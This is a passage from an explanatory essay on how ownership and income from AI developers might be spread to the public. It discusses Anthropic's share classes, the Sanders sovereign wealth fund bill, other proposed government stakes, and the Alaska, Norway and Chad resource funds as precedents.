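| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, as Zinner explains, and the founders' single share is enough to decide all three. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant at the IPO, and the existing trustees fill vacancies. Public shareholders therefore cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes, though the founders cannot choose a majority of the board by themselves.

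Issuing new shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. Lichtenberg describes two situations in which the public's votes would count for more. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, it is split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The founders also lose this share if fewer than three of the seven remain in their company for 90 days.

It is uncertain how independent the Trust will be. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. A few weeks before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found nothing in the company's then-current charter that let shareholders override the Trust, but noted that the agreement governing the Trust was not public.

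If people around the world owned Class A shares in the proportions Bostrom estimates for shares in general, the Gini coefficient he uses to measure inequality would be 0.90 to 0.92 for income from those shares. It would be 0.95 to 0.96 for the general vote, because seven people cast 50.1% of the votes. The votes would therefore be about as unequal as in his American national project. Even the higher coefficient understates the founders' power, since 50.1% of the votes is enough to win every simple majority.

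Anthropic defends the separation as a way to protect its mission. As a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and it intends the trustees to have no financial stake in the outcome. The argument has some merit, because shareholders who want quick profits might vote against a costly delay for safety, and giving votes to millions more shareholders would not necessarily make the company more careful. But the separation also requires the public to trust a small group that it did not choose and cannot remove.

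Unequal voting rights are also common among companies that go public. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. A plan for wide shareholding that lets the companies set voting rights is therefore likely to spread income much more widely than control.

The income may also take a long time to arrive. Mowshowitz titled one section of his commentary on the filing "There Will Be No Dividends". Until the company pays dividends, a shareholder who wants cash has to sell shares.

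### Shares sold and shares pledged

The founders have sold some shares and pledged to give others away. The seven founders each owned about 240 million Class A shares, for a total of about 1.7 billion, or roughly 9% of the company after the IPO. They planned to sell $1.75 billion worth in the offering (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*), a little over 1% of their holdings at the offer price. The buyers now own those shares, and the founders cannot take them back.

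The founders have pledged to give away shares worth more than the public offering raised, but they still own those shares. If they kept every pledge, their rights to the company's income would fall to about 2% of the total, but their voting majority would stay the same.

A sale and a gift also affect the recipient's wealth differently. Somebody who buys ten Anthropic shares for $830 is no richer that day, and gains only if the shares later do better than whatever else they would have done with the money. A gift of the same shares makes the recipient $830 richer at once, even if they could never have spared the cash. Selling shares to the public therefore spreads the chance of future gains among people with savings, and people without savings get that chance only if somebody gives them assets.

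### Universal basic capital

To set up universal basic capital, a government could open an account in each person's name and put shares in it.

The amounts would be small at first if the scheme covered the whole world. ABC News calculated that $1 trillion split among all 8.2 billion people comes to almost $122 each, and all of Anthropic, at its offer price, would come to about $183 each. Nobody could live on the income from that, so an account holding AI shares is mostly a bet that they will become far more valuable. A hundredfold rise would turn $183 into $18,300. Shares in one developer could also become worthless if a rival won, which is a reason to hold several developers or a broad fund, though a broad fund would gain less from AI.

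Designers also have to choose between voting and non-voting shares. Trammell and Ho note that voting shares cost slightly more. If each of a hundred million people had one vote, few would have much reason to study a company's plans, so account holders would probably delegate their votes, which makes the choice of delegate important. Dai recalled that small investors in Anthropic's early funding round would have held their stakes through a separate vehicle whose manager cast the votes. Under pass-through voting, the manager would instead follow each investor's instructions.

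Voting shares may give their holders little control if a company's charter gives someone else a lasting majority, as Anthropic's does. Trammell and Ho mention a different kind of right, which would let minority shareholders veto certain changes to company policy. For example, a charter might let the holders of a tenth of the shares block any change to how the company divides its profits. Citizens could use such a veto to protect their income without holding a majority, though it would not let them run the company.

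The hardest choice is how to limit resale. If people can sell their shares immediately, those who need money will sell, and ownership may soon be concentrated again. A government could forbid sales before a certain age, or allow each person to sell only a small fraction of their shares each year. It would also have to restrict borrowing against the shares, or people could get around the limit by pledging their future income to a lender. Trammell and Ho note that American law already stops people from borrowing against their Social Security benefits.

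A ban on sales, though, stops someone from selling shares to pay for an operation this year. A shareholder can benefit from a share by collecting dividends, voting or selling. If a company pays no dividends, an account holder with non-voting shares can do none of these until the ban ends. A long ban therefore makes more sense for shares that pay dividends, or for a fund that must pay out a fixed part of its value each year.

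### American children's accounts

The United States has begun something similar for children. Under a law passed in July 2025, the Treasury deposits $1,000 in an investment account, called a Trump Account, for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents sign up. Families can add up to $5,000 a year. The money must go into low-cost funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or another index of mainly American shares. The child generally cannot withdraw anything before the year they turn 18.

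These accounts give children some exposure to AI, but very little to the companies that specialise in developing it. Anthropic was not in the S&P 500 when it went public, as ABC News noted, and OpenAI did not plan to sell shares to the public until 2027. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 therefore owned neither directly in November 2026. It did own shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, which develops its own models, and indirectly owned part of Anthropic through Alphabet and Amazon.

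At the offer price, Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic were worth about $420 billion. If the companies in the index are worth $60 trillion in total, that indirect stake makes up 0.7% of the index, or about $7 of a $1,000 deposit. A hundredfold rise in Anthropic's value would add about $690 to the account if nothing else changed. The chipmaker Nvidia, worth $3.6 trillion, would account for about $60 of the same deposit. The children would gain much more if AI raised profits across the whole economy, but little if the profits went mainly to a few developers outside the index.

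The accounts give children no direct say over the companies either, because fund managers normally cast the votes. Three of them, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies, according to a 2017 estimate that Bostrom cites. The scheme also covers only American citizens born in four particular years, so it leaves out nearly everyone his comparison counted as excluded from an American national project.

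A scheme could instead put developers' shares directly into people's accounts. If the shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund were divided equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about a tenth of a share, worth $8.60 at the offer price. If they were divided among Americans alone, each American would get about $200 in shares. The fund's shares carry no votes, but shares of that class generally convert into Class A shares when they pass to an unaffiliated owner, so the recipients would probably get votes.

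## Government stakes in AI companies

Most people will never buy shares in an AI developer, but a government or public body could hold shares on their behalf, which is called a *public stake*. If the stake covers several developers, the whole population gains if any of them wins, much as the ten developers would have gained from pooling their companies. However, officials usually control the shares and any income from them.

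By the summer of 2026, President Trump, the democratic socialist senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI all supported some kind of public stake in American AI companies. They disagreed about how large the stake should be, from 1% of a company to half of it, and whether it should be voluntary for the companies.

### A yearly tax paid in shares

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an American Equity Fund in 2021. Companies above a certain valuation would pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, according to a passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. A similar tax on private land would be paid in cash. Every adult citizen would get a yearly distribution of money and shares, which Altman thought could be worth about $13,500 within a decade.

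Under this plan the public's holding grows slowly. If a company transfers a 2.5% stake to the public every year, its other owners keep 97.5% of what they held the year before. The public would own about 12% of the company after five years, 22% after ten and half after 27 or so. A developer that gained a decisive advantage in the sixth year could stop transferring shares, leaving the public with only 12%.

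### Gifts from the developers

OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals it called "early and exploratory". One of them is a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Altman's earlier plan specified a tax rate, but this one, as The Decoder noted, leaves the financing for policymakers and AI companies to settle.

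Altman had spent about a year promoting a public stake in AI companies to the Trump administration, according to Axios' *Trump*, a June 2026 report on the president's sudden interest in the idea. Industry supporters were discussing stakes of 1–5%. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates, and that Anthropic was not taking part.

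In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) described the discussions as "early talks". Altman also wanted the other leading developers to give 5% each, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Under that condition, OpenAI would lose no ground to those rivals, because they would give up the same fraction.

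A 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each American little at current prices. Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence* put the company's value at $852 billion around the time of the April paper. The stake would then be worth about $43 billion, or $125 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. A fund that paid out 5% of its value every year would give each person about $6 a year. To pay $1,000 a year from the same stake, OpenAI would have to be worth about $137 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

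A company might have selfish reasons to give the government a stake. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. These motives are compatible with the case for acting early, but the public may be getting its 5% in exchange for weaker rules or an implicit promise to rescue the companies. Nobody has published the terms.

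Sanders's staff, in a summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, say Anthropic has proposed "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". The phrase doesn't specify how large the stakes would be or how the funds would acquire them. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put more weight on taxation. He wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could finance a universal basic income, and that "universal capital accounts" would be another option.

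According to Cameron's critical essay on the Trump and Sanders proposals, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026), a government wealth fund for AI was still only an idea under discussion in October 2026.

### What the government got from Intel

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how such a deal works in practice. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, which gave it just under 10% of the company for $8.9 billion. The money came from federal programmes that had already awarded it to Intel, mostly as grants for building chip factories. Intel thus had to give up shares for support it had expected to receive without them. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign.

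The stake carries very little control. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By contrast, as a condition of U.S. Steel's merger with Nippon Steel, the government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions but brings in no income.

Intel had suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government could expect cash only if Intel resumed payments or the government sold shares. Even then, citizens have no right to the money. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 such federal deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, and explains that any income goes to the government with no set purpose. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, knows of no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people who lose work because of AI.

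So Intel is a good precedent for acquiring shares quickly. It is a poor one for distributing anything.

### How the Sanders bill would take half

Sanders wants a far larger transfer, without the companies' consent. In June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate, which would take half of AI companies' shares as a tax and put them in a fund at the Treasury. Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed that month supported a transfer of this size.

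Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto it if Congress passed it.

The tax would apply to any company with AI receipts of more than $200 million a year. The bill defines AI business broadly, to include data centres, the chips and networking equipment inside them, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of any model whose training used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A chipmaker that has never trained a large model would still owe half its shares. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, and the tax would apply only to the AI part. On a strict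 reading, the separation rules would also force Amazon and Google to give up their holdings in Anthropic, because no company with a non-AI business may hold an AI company.

Any shares a company pays in tax must be newly issued. A company with 100 shares has to issue 100 more to the Treasury instead of handing over 50 existing ones, as the American Action Forum explains in *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis of the bill. An investor who owned ten of the original shares still owns ten, but they now make up 5% of the company instead of 10%. This fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to others is called *dilution*. Since the Treasury pays nothing for the new shares, the investor's shares also lose about half their value.

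Companies often issue new shares to investors and employees, which would dilute the public's stake if the fund held a fixed number of shares. The bill prevents this with a matching levy. If a company issues 20 shares to employees, for example, it must issue another 20 to the fund.

The bill would give the Treasury half of each class of shares, overriding any company rule that prevents this. Anthropic would therefore have to create a second Class F share, even though the founders hold the only one now and ordinary new issues cannot dilute it. If the two shares split the 50.1% of votes that the single share now carries, the fund would have about 25% of the general vote from Class F and another 25% from Class A. The founders would lose their majority, leaving no holder with more than half the vote.

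Half of the votes is normally enough to defeat a shareholder resolution but not quite enough to pass one. If a company underpaid, the penalty would raise the levy from 50% to 60% and give the fund a clear majority.

### Who would vote the shares

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's approval, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. One member would represent labour and one public safety or national security. Others would need experience of AI, privacy or running a large fund. Members would serve for five years. They could not hold shares in AI companies, or work for an AI company in the five years after leaving.

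The commission would also put as many representatives on each company's board as its votes allow. Directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders, but these representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders could not sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit. Sanders told reporters that the commission could work to stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses.

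He presents this as democratic control, but voters would have only indirect influence over the commission. Up to four of its seven members may belong to the same party, so a party that held the presidency and both houses could appoint a majority from its own ranks.

The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress long ago gave the same protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two of them without alleging any of these faults. If a president could also dismiss these commissioners and then fill their seats, one person would have heavy influence over half the votes in every large American AI company. The requirement to choose from congressional lists would slow the president down, but it would help little if the president's allies wrote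 the lists.

### Following the money

The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the proposed fund would start with $7 trillion. The bill sets the yearly distribution at 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs. At the starting value, 5% is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million residents, which is close to what Alaska's oil fund paid each resident in 2025.

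The estimate implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. If OpenAI is worth $852 billion and Anthropic is worth its later offer price of $1.5 trillion, half of each comes to only $1.2 trillion combined. Most of the fund would therefore have to be shares in chipmakers, cloud businesses and other companies, whose values depend on how the forced separations turn out.

The bill would not guarantee anybody a payment, even if the fund were worth $7 trillion. In its text, 5% of the fund's value is "authorized to be appropriated", which in American budget law means that Congress may vote to spend the money later. The Treasury could not spend anything until both houses agreed on a sum and a use for it and the president signed the act. If they did not agree, the shares would stay in the fund. The statement in Sanders's summary that the fund "will distribute" 5% of its value is therefore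 misleading.

Congress can avoid a yearly vote on spending by appropriating money permanently, as it did in the Social Security Act. Pensions therefore continue even when Congress cannot pass a budget. Sanders's bill transfers the companies' shares into the fund automatically, but has no equivalent rule for paying money out. It also allows Congress to spend the distribution on health care, education, housing or the environment, which would leave less for direct payments.

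The fund might not have the cash for distributions either. The bill provides that no distribution "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. This seems to leave the commission free to sell if it chooses, although Roll Call describes the provision as a ban on selling. Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

To collect $350 billion on half of the shares, the fund would need the companies to pay $700 billion a year in dividends, because private shareholders would receive as much as the public. That is 5% of the companies' total value, whereas large American companies have recently paid a little over 1% of theirs. At 1%, the fund would get $70 billion, or about $205 per person. The commission could press for dividends through its directors, but the companies could not invest the money they paid out, and the commission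 also has a duty to keep them solvent.

If the commission sold shares to make up the difference, it would need to find buyers for up to $350 billion worth in a year, more than four times what Anthropic raised in its record offering. It would also lose votes with each sale. The matching levy applies only when companies issue new shares, so it would not restore any stake the commission had sold.

Sanders's office argues that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the losses, not the government. The government would lose no purchase money, because it would not have paid for the shares. But a household that relied on $1,000 a year from the fund would lose $500 of it if the fund's value fell by half.

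### Objections to the bill

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that political directors and heavy dilution would discourage investment and slow innovation. The bill does have a serious flaw here. For example, private owners and the fund might each own half of a company worth $200 billion after the levy. If the company then raised $20 billion from new investors for a data centre, the investors would get $20 billion of new shares for their money, and the fund would get another $20 billion of new shares for nothing.

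If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company's value rises to $220 billion. The new investors hold $20 billion of that, the fund holds $110 billion and the original private owners hold $90 billion, $10 billion less than before. The original owners break even only if the data centre is worth $40 billion, twice its cost, and many useful projects would not be worth that much. If the company borrowed the $20 billion instead, it would issue no shares and trigger no levy, so the bill would push companies towards debt.

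The fund could remove this problem by paying for its matching shares, although it would need money to buy them. It would then share the cost of growth as well as the gains. The $200 million threshold would still be a problem, because a start-up whose annual receipts rose from $199 million to $201 million would lose half its shares. Its founders might hold down sales or sell the business before it reaches the threshold.

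Sanders may be less troubled by slower investment than his critics are. When he announced the bill, he said of AI that the public "must have the ability to slow it down". Someone who thinks AI development is moving too fast could see a levy that delays some data centres as a benefit. However, if a company had to issue shares to pay for safety research or more powerful models, the matching levy would reduce spending on either just as readily.

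Companies might also leave the country, but the bill makes it hard to leave only on paper. If a foreign company buys an American AI company, American tax law would treat the buyer as domestic if the old shareholders end up with more than half of the buyer, or if executives still run it mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income is there. Companies with substantial business in their new home country are exempt, so a developer willing to move real operations might escape. The rules would not cover a start-up founded abroad, and a company that stayed could still move valuable assets out of the part that pays the levy.

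The think tank's other main concern is competition. One commission would hold half of each rival developer and instruct its directors to pursue the same goals. American law generally forbids a person from serving on the boards of two competing companies, because that person could help them stop competing. The bill would prohibit the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors' conduct, or in any way that has that effect, and would require it to publish its votes every quarter. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the prohibition when all the directors have identical instructions.

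The prohibition could also remove one of the best reasons for a public stake. Suppose five developers are close to releasing a dangerous kind of model, and each would wait if it knew the others would. A shareholder with half the votes in all five is unusually well placed to arrange a delay. But that delay would be coordination among competitors, so the commission might break the law by using its votes to arrange it. The drafters would have to exempt safety decisions and then stop companies from passing off ordinary collusion as safety.

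Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with such a large stake would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. The bill forbids the commission from using the fund to rescue an AI company, but Congress could still vote for a rescue from general taxation. The government would face a similar conflict if it had to regulate companies whose profits it wants. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of government stakes overlook the "civic dividends", which would count in favour of a stake even in years when it paid no cash.

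### Who holds the claim

Citizens would own shares directly under Altman's 2021 plan and the kind of capital accounts Amodei mentioned. In the other schemes, a public body would own them.

| Scheme | How the shares arrive | Who holds them | What a citizen has |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (2021) | Yearly tax of 2.5% of market value | A fund, then citizens | Shares and cash in a personal account |
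| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (2026) | Not specified | A fund | A possible payment from the returns |
| Reported 5% stake in OpenAI (2026) | Gift | The government or a public fund | Nothing until the parties set terms |
| Anthropic's wealth fund idea | Not specified | A national fund | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Universal capital accounts | Not specified | Citizens | Assets in a personal account |
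| Intel stake (2025) | Purchase with money already awarded | The Commerce Department | No direct claim |
| Sanders bill (2026) | One-off levy of half, then matching issues | A fund within the Treasury | Whatever Congress appropriates |

Citizens would get less protection from the Sanders bill than the name "trust fund" suggests. The beneficiary of a private trust can sue a trustee who keeps the money. A federal trust fund, however, is a Treasury account whose purpose Congress can change by passing another law. The Supreme Court held in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers who had paid Social Security taxes had no accrued property right to their benefits. Americans who had paid nothing into an AI fund would have an even weaker case. If a later Congress spent the dividends on the army, or sold the shares back to the companies at a low price, citizens could vote against its members but probably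 couldn't sue on the grounds that the fund was their property.

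## What Alaska's and Norway's funds guarantee

For decades, Alaska and Norway have each put oil money into a *permanent fund*, a public investment fund that keeps its capital and spends or pays out some of its value or earnings. Sanders and OpenAI propose doing the same with AI shares. Both funds have survived many changes of government, but they protect their capital much better than they protect anyone's payment.

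### Alaska's principal

In 1976, shortly before the state began receiving large oil revenues, Alaska's voters amended their constitution to create the Permanent Fund. At least 25% of the state's oil royalties and certain other mineral income must go into the fund, and the state may use the principal only for investments that produce income. Jay Hammond, the governor who proposed the fund, wanted to save part of the money for later generations and stop politicians from wasting it. Spending the principal would require another constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters.

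The constitution protects only part of the fund. Investment income goes into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend through its ordinary budget. The fund's total value, $91.9 billion according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), includes this reserve. A state law sets the yearly withdrawal at 5% of the fund's average value over five years, and this money now supplies more than 60% of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), which manages the investments. A later legislature could replace that law.

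### The dividend and the veto

The 1976 amendment does not mention a dividend. The legislature created one by statute in 1980, with larger payments for people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court ruled that this treated newer residents unequally, so the first payments, in 1982, were $1,000 for everyone. The statute sets the amount in three steps:

1. The fund's managers add up its net income over the last five years and take 21% of the total.
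2. They transfer half of that sum to a dividend account.
3. The state's revenue department divides the money by the number of eligible residents.

For example, if the fund earns $4 billion a year for five years, 21% of the total is $4.2 billion, and half of that is $2.1 billion. With 600,000 eligible residents, each gets $3,500. Residents thus get slightly more than half of the fund's average annual income, and a single bad year reduces the dividend only a little.

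In 2016 the legislature approved a transfer of about $1.362 billion, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it, leaving $695.65 million. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but it met in July and never voted on an override. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022, about half of what the legislature had approved.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that the dividend statute was such a law. They said the money should therefore move automatically every year, without a budget appropriation that a governor could veto. The argument was reasonable, because the state's attorney general had thought in 1980 that the legislature could probably make dividends automatic, and in 1994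 the Alaska Supreme Court had described the transfers as automatic.

The Alaska Supreme Court nevertheless ruled against them in 2017. *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* explains that the state's constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted politicians to weigh every programme against the others each year. The judges held that the 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund but not income coming out, and they found no sign that anyone had told voters otherwise before the vote. They also upheld the veto, because a governor may cut the money for a payment even if a statute seems to require that payment. Without another constitutional amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

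So the payment had always depended on the consent of the legislature and the governor, though it looked automatic for more than thirty years and nobody knew for certain that it wasn't until a governor refused.

### What Alaskans have received since

Payments have varied widely since the ruling. Alaskans each received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, according to Juneau Empire's *This year’s official Permanent Fund dividend*, and $1,702 in 2024, according to the same newspaper's *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,900 for 2025, but the legislature set the payment at $1,000, which KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) called the smallest dividend in the state's history after inflation. The 2026 payment was $1,200, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026), but $200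 of that was a separate payment to help with energy costs.

Legislators have a budgetary reason to keep the dividend low. Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) put the expected cost of the 2025 payment at $685.3 million, which implies about 685,000 recipients. Paying each of them $3,900 would have cost about $2 billion more, which exceeds the $1.4 billion cost of the state's entire education department.

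Lawmakers also have a reason to keep paying something. Since 2020, the newspaper noted, they have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. The pattern held in 2026 only because of the energy payment, and a few elections are weak evidence, since oil prices also affect what the state can afford. But many households plan around the money. Fortune (2025) described a mother who expected to cover a $2,600 bill with her own payment and those of her two sons. Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982, and a politician who abolished it would have to answer to the more than 600,000 people who receive it. Their expectations have helped keep the dividend in existence but have done much less to protect its size.

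Alaskans have a chance of a payment from the state's fund in any year they qualify as residents. They cannot sell that chance or leave it to their children, and they lose it if they move away for good. If the fund were instead split equally among dividend recipients, each would own about $134,000.

### Norway's fund and its spending rule

Norway's fund is about 25 times as large as Alaska's. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or $2.3 trillion, according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). That is about $410,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people, but the fund doesn't pay them a dividend.

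Norway's *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* makes the state the owner of the fund. The state's oil taxes, its income from its own stakes in oil fields and its dividends from the oil company Equinor go into the fund. Legally, the fund is an account at the central bank, Norges Bank, which invests a matching sum under rules that the finance ministry sets. The bank must invest all of it outside Norway.

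Money can leave the fund only for the national budget, and only if parliament passes a resolution. The government also may not borrow to pay for its budget while the fund has capital, so it can't appear to save while running up debts. These rules have narrow exceptions. For example, if the state's normal account at the central bank stops working, the cabinet can draw on the fund without waiting for parliament.

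All of these rules are ordinary law. Norway's constitution does not mention the fund, so a simple majority in parliament could rewrite the act or spend the entire capital. On paper, Norway's $2.3 trillion has weaker protection than Alaska's principal.

The best-known limit on spending is an agreement among the main parties, not a provision of the act. Since 2001 they have agreed that the state should spend, on average over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they first put at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. Governments can exceed the guideline in a recession and are supposed to stay below it in a boom. They rarely used more than 3% even when the guideline was 4%, according to The Nordic Page's *New Record in Oil Money Spending in Norway* (2016).

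Parties could raise the percentage again without changing any law. Each percentage point is worth about 220 billion kroner a year at the fund's present size, so the temptation to raise it is considerable. Yet planned spending for 2027 is within the guideline. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reported that the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner of oil money that year. That is about 2.8% of the fund's September value. The government needed other parties' votes, and the deal it reached with them in November added 7.4 billion kroner, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). The total was still about 45 billion kroner below 3% of the fund's value.

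Such deals can be hard to reach. A year earlier, two of the four parties negotiating with Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre initially refused to support the budget, according to *Støre averted a budget ‘crisis’* (Norway's News in English, 2025). A prime minister who wanted to raid the fund would need the support of several parties that want to spend the money on different things.

The two funds' main protections rank as follows, from hardest to easiest to change:

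| Protection | Where it comes from | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska's principal | Constitution | Two-thirds of each house and a majority of voters |
| Alaska's 5% withdrawal | Statute | Legislature and governor |
| Norway's ban on investing at home | Statute | Majority in parliament |
| Norway's rule that money leaves only through the budget | Statute | Majority in parliament |
| Alaska's dividend formula | Statute that does not bind the yearly budget | Legislature or governor, in any year |
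| Norway's 3% guideline | Agreement between parties | Majority in parliament, in any year |
| Alaska's habit of paying some dividend | Custom | Legislature or governor, in any year |

A rule's legal status is a poor predictor of whether politicians will follow it. Norwegian parties have kept to a guideline with no legal force, while Alaska's politicians have ignored a formula that is still law.

### Why no Norwegian owns a share of the fund

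Norway's planners wanted to protect the economy from too much money at once. If the state spent all its oil income at home, employers would compete for the same workers, wages and prices would rise, and exporters outside the oil industry would lose business. The committee that proposed the fund therefore wanted to invest the money abroad, according to the Centre for Public Impact's history of the fund. It also doubted that the state could commit itself to saving, so it recommended limits on the budget.

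Large cash payments to citizens would have caused the same problem as large government spending, because people would have spent much of the money in Norway. Individual accounts would have put at risk the act's aim of making oil wealth benefit "both current and future generations". If today's Norwegians each owned $410,000 of the fund, they could sell it and leave nothing for people not yet born.

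Sending the money through the budget lets parliament compare its possible uses with one another and with lower taxes. The amount for 2027 is roughly $11,500 per person, more than nine times Alaska's latest dividend. Norwegians receive it as hospitals, schools, pensions or lower taxes. Sick or elderly people therefore benefit more than healthy workers, which would not happen with an equal dividend.

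The drawback is that no citizen has a legal claim to defend. The act gives nobody a right to a particular sum, and it prevents the fund from suing or being sued. If parliament spent the fund on something useless, Norwegians could vote against the parties responsible at the next election, but they could not sue for their shares.

### Chad's oil law and the London account

Chad's arrangement seemed stricter than either of these. In the 1990s a group of oil companies wanted to drill in southern Chad and build a pipeline through Cameroon to the coast. Chad was one of the world's poorest countries and had a long history of civil war. The companies and their banks refused to go ahead without an international development lender as a partner, and the World Bank agreed to take part.

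The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009) describes the safeguards on Chad's oil income. A 1999 law set out how future income would be divided. The companies would pay it into an escrow account in London, which would release money only on agreed conditions. Of every $100 in royalties left after loan repayments, $10 would go to a fund for future generations, $4.50 to the oil-producing region, $72 to "priority sectors" such as health and education, and $13.50 to the general budget. A nine-member committee, including four members from civil society, had to approve spending on priority sectors but had no power to enforce its decisions.

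The first warning came in 2000, when the government used much of a $25 million bonus from the oil companies to buy military equipment. Oil began to flow in 2003, earlier than expected, and its price rose sharply. In 2005 the government asked the Bank to agree to looser rules, and the Bank refused. On 29 December Chad changed the law anyway. It abolished the fund for future generations, used the $36 million already in it to cover the budget deficit, and added security to the priority sectors.

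A week later the Bank froze the government's withdrawals from the London account and suspended payments on all its projects in Chad. The Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006) put the suspended aid at about $124 million.

At the Chadian government's request, the oil companies then stopped paying into the account for a time, after getting a waiver from the Bank and another lender. The evaluators mention unconfirmed reports that the government had threatened to nationalise the companies' operations. One person they interviewed said the account had turned out to offer very little protection.

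The Bank and Chad reached a new agreement in July 2006. The Bank, which had already resumed lending, accepted the end of the fund for future generations, and Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on priority sectors. GlobalCapital reported that Chadian campaign groups called the Bank's trust in President Idriss Déby "inexplicable". In 2007 the government spent only about 58% on those sectors, mainly because military spending had risen sharply.

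The Bank gave up in 2008 and asked Chad to repay its loans early. Chad paid the full $65.7 million on 5 September. Four days later the Bank announced that Chad had failed to keep key parts of the agreement. Climate Diplomacy's *World Bank cancel's oil deal with Chad* (2008) reproduces the Bank's statement.

### How the Bank lost its leverage

In 2000 the Bank could have delayed the pipeline by withdrawing. The evaluators were almost certain that rising oil prices would have led to its construction anyway, perhaps a year or two later, but even a delay mattered to a government with annual revenue of only about $112 million. By 2008 the pipeline was working and revenue had passed $2 billion a year, almost 90% of it from oil. The $65.7 million that Chad repaid was about 12 days' revenue, and the government could have replaced the $124 million of suspended aid with a little over three weeks' revenue.

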